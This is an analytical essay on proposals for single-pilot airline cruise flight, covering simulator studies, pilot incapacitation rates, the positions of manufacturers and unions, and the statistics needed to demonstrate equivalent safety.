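The larger worry in an emergency is whether one person can do the work of two. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested the cruise proposal in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone.

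In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill over the Atlantic near Portugal, seemed to recover and then became critical, while high winds closed Lisbon airport. In the second, one hydraulic system overheated, and another lost its fluid as soon as the captain returned. To imitate sleep inertia, the researchers told captains not to touch anything or join in decisions for 15 minutes after the other pilot called them back.

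Most of the lone pilots found the medical emergency manageable, and the median rating for mental demand was 3.0 out of 10. The median for the hydraulic failures was 7.9, but two pilots gave the maximum of 10 and two gave zero. The autopilot kept working throughout, and several pilots said the same failures would have been much harder on an older aircraft.

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain, and in four of those the crew later changed the airport. One pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and realised only while explaining the decision to the captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed because an alarm sounded.

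Waiting for the captain also had a drawback. One first officer kept flying towards Iceland, further from the airports in Britain, so that the captain could take part in the decision, although the display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. In 11 of the 18 runs, captains broke the 15-minute rule by helping early. A real captain with a failing aircraft and a busy first officer would surely be tempted to do the same, even while still half asleep.

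The experiment had no runs in which both pilots stayed in the cockpit, so it can't show how many of these errors a full crew would have made. Crews also made questionable choices together. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, which made every nearby runway look too short. The captains waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar instead of actually sleeping, and they knew that somebody would soon call them back.

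In the study's other experiment, which did include a comparison, crews in an A320 simulator handled an engine fire about equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period with one pilot at the controls. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the result is weak evidence of how crews would handle a fire that broke out while one pilot was asleep. Few crews took part, so finding no difference is also weak evidence that there is none. Pilots also reported difficulty working as a crew again after the interruption.

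### How often pilots become incapacitated

Medical incapacitation is rare. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours, based on an FAA study of US airline pilots. The same project's report on single-pilot flights cites that study for a rate of 0.45 per *ten* million hours, so one of the figures must be an error. The higher figure is more plausible, because the report on cruise flights puts the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, apparently per flight hour.

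The American figures are also old. The FAA study covers 1993 to 1998, and another set, which the FAA published in 1993, covers 1980 to 1989. In the earlier period, scheduled airlines had 51 recorded cases of incapacitation, and the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely in all of them. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. We can't convert these counts to rates without the number of flights in each group, but the second pilot probably accounts for much of the difference.

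Nobody systematically reports partial incapacitation, in which a pilot can still do some of the job, so the European study surveyed pilots about it. Respondents had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 4,000 times the medical rate. At the surveyed rate, it would happen in about one in every 200 shifts of two and a half hours. The survey result probably overstates the danger, because the survey did not define subtle incapacitation, many pilots counted tiredness, and pilots who had noticed a case may have been more likely to answer. But it leaves out every case that the colleague failed to notice.

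Two pilots protect each other best when their illnesses are independent. If each pilot has a chance *p* of becoming incapacitated in an hour, the chance that both do so on a flight of *T* hours is about

(*p* × *T*)²

With *p* at 0.45 per million, both pilots would be incapacitated on about one ten-hour flight in 50 billion. The true risk must be higher, because fumes, a loss of cabin pressure or the same bad meal can affect both pilots. In a 1991 worldwide survey of airline pilots, stomach and bowel trouble caused 58% of the incapacitations.

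### What manufacturers and pilots' unions argue

Manufacturers argue that modern airliners are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, given some new systems, procedures and training. In a 2022 presentation cited in Rutten and colleagues' report on single-pilot flights, Airbus listed design aims that included managing drowsiness, giving the pilot more help with failures and allowing a safe toilet break. The manufacturers' best evidence is probably the existing practice of controlled rest and the A350 experiment, in which lone pilots completed the checklists for a hydraulic failure.

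Manufacturers would benefit from selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, but the European researchers expected no economic gain from the cruise proposal under current limits on pilots' working hours. Any saving would have to come from relaxing those limits so that, for instance, two pilots could fly a route that now needs three. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried that a lone pilot might then wait too long to wake a resting colleague. If the flight could legally reach its destination only when both pilots had rested, waking the colleague early might mean abandoning the trip.

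The unions' case relies heavily on the European study. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, cited it in a paper for ICAO's Assembly and argued that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot "without compromising safety". This claim goes further than the study's conclusion that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety. The incapacitation records from the 1980s are stronger evidence for the unions, although they come from aircraft with much less automation.

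Unions have an interest too, because smaller crews would mean fewer jobs for their members. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reports that EASA paused its work after strong opposition from unions such as ALPA. EASA gives only technical reasons for the pause. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association considers the idea stalled "for the time being at least", which seems a fair reading of EASA's position.

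### Why equivalent safety is hard to show

Fatal accidents are so rare that an airline could fly with one pilot for decades without learning whether it was as safe as flying with two. If, for example, two-pilot crews had one fatal accident in every 10 million hours of cruise, then by the 3/*n* rule of thumb it would take 30 million hours of cruise with one pilot and no fatal accidents to show with 95% confidence that the new rate was no higher.

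But an arrangement exactly as safe as two pilots would average three accidents in that time, so its chance of having none and passing the test would be e⁻³, or about 5%.

A fairer test allows for some accidents and is designed to rule out only a stated increase in risk. In 100 million flight hours, there would be ten accidents on average if one pilot were as safe as two, and 20 if one pilot were twice as dangerous. If regulators approved the change after 12 or fewer accidents, they would approve an equally safe arrangement 79% of the time and one that is twice as dangerous only 4% of the time.

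| Increase in risk to rule out | Accidents expected if one pilot is as safe as two | Hours of one-pilot cruise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 10 | 100 million |
| 10% | about 650 | 6.5 billion |

A fleet of 100 single-pilot aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 330 years to reach 100 million hours. No regulator would wait that long or allow the experiment to continue after the first few accidents.

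The alternative is to test the parts separately. If regulators accept one catastrophe from medical incapacitation per billion hours, and pilots become incapacitated 0.45 times per million hours, the backup can fail in at most one in 450 incapacitations. By the same rule of thumb, engineers could demonstrate this with about 1,350 realistic simulator trials without a failure. If the rate were 0.45 per ten million hours, 135 trials would be enough, so the slip in the European reports changes the number of trials needed tenfold.

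This approach suits incapacitation because researchers can define and stage it. Cross-checking is much harder to test because it also protects against mistakes nobody has thought of. No one knows how many accidents the second pilot's checks prevent.

EASA intends to try new technology in two-pilot cockpits first, which could supply some of the missing data. Airlines could record how often one pilot corrects the other, and compare a monitoring system's alerts with what the other pilot noticed. False alarms and missed drowsiness would show up fairly soon. Testing whether the system detects complete incapacitation would take much longer, because at 0.45 cases per million hours, a fleet that flew five million hours a year would have only about two cases a year.
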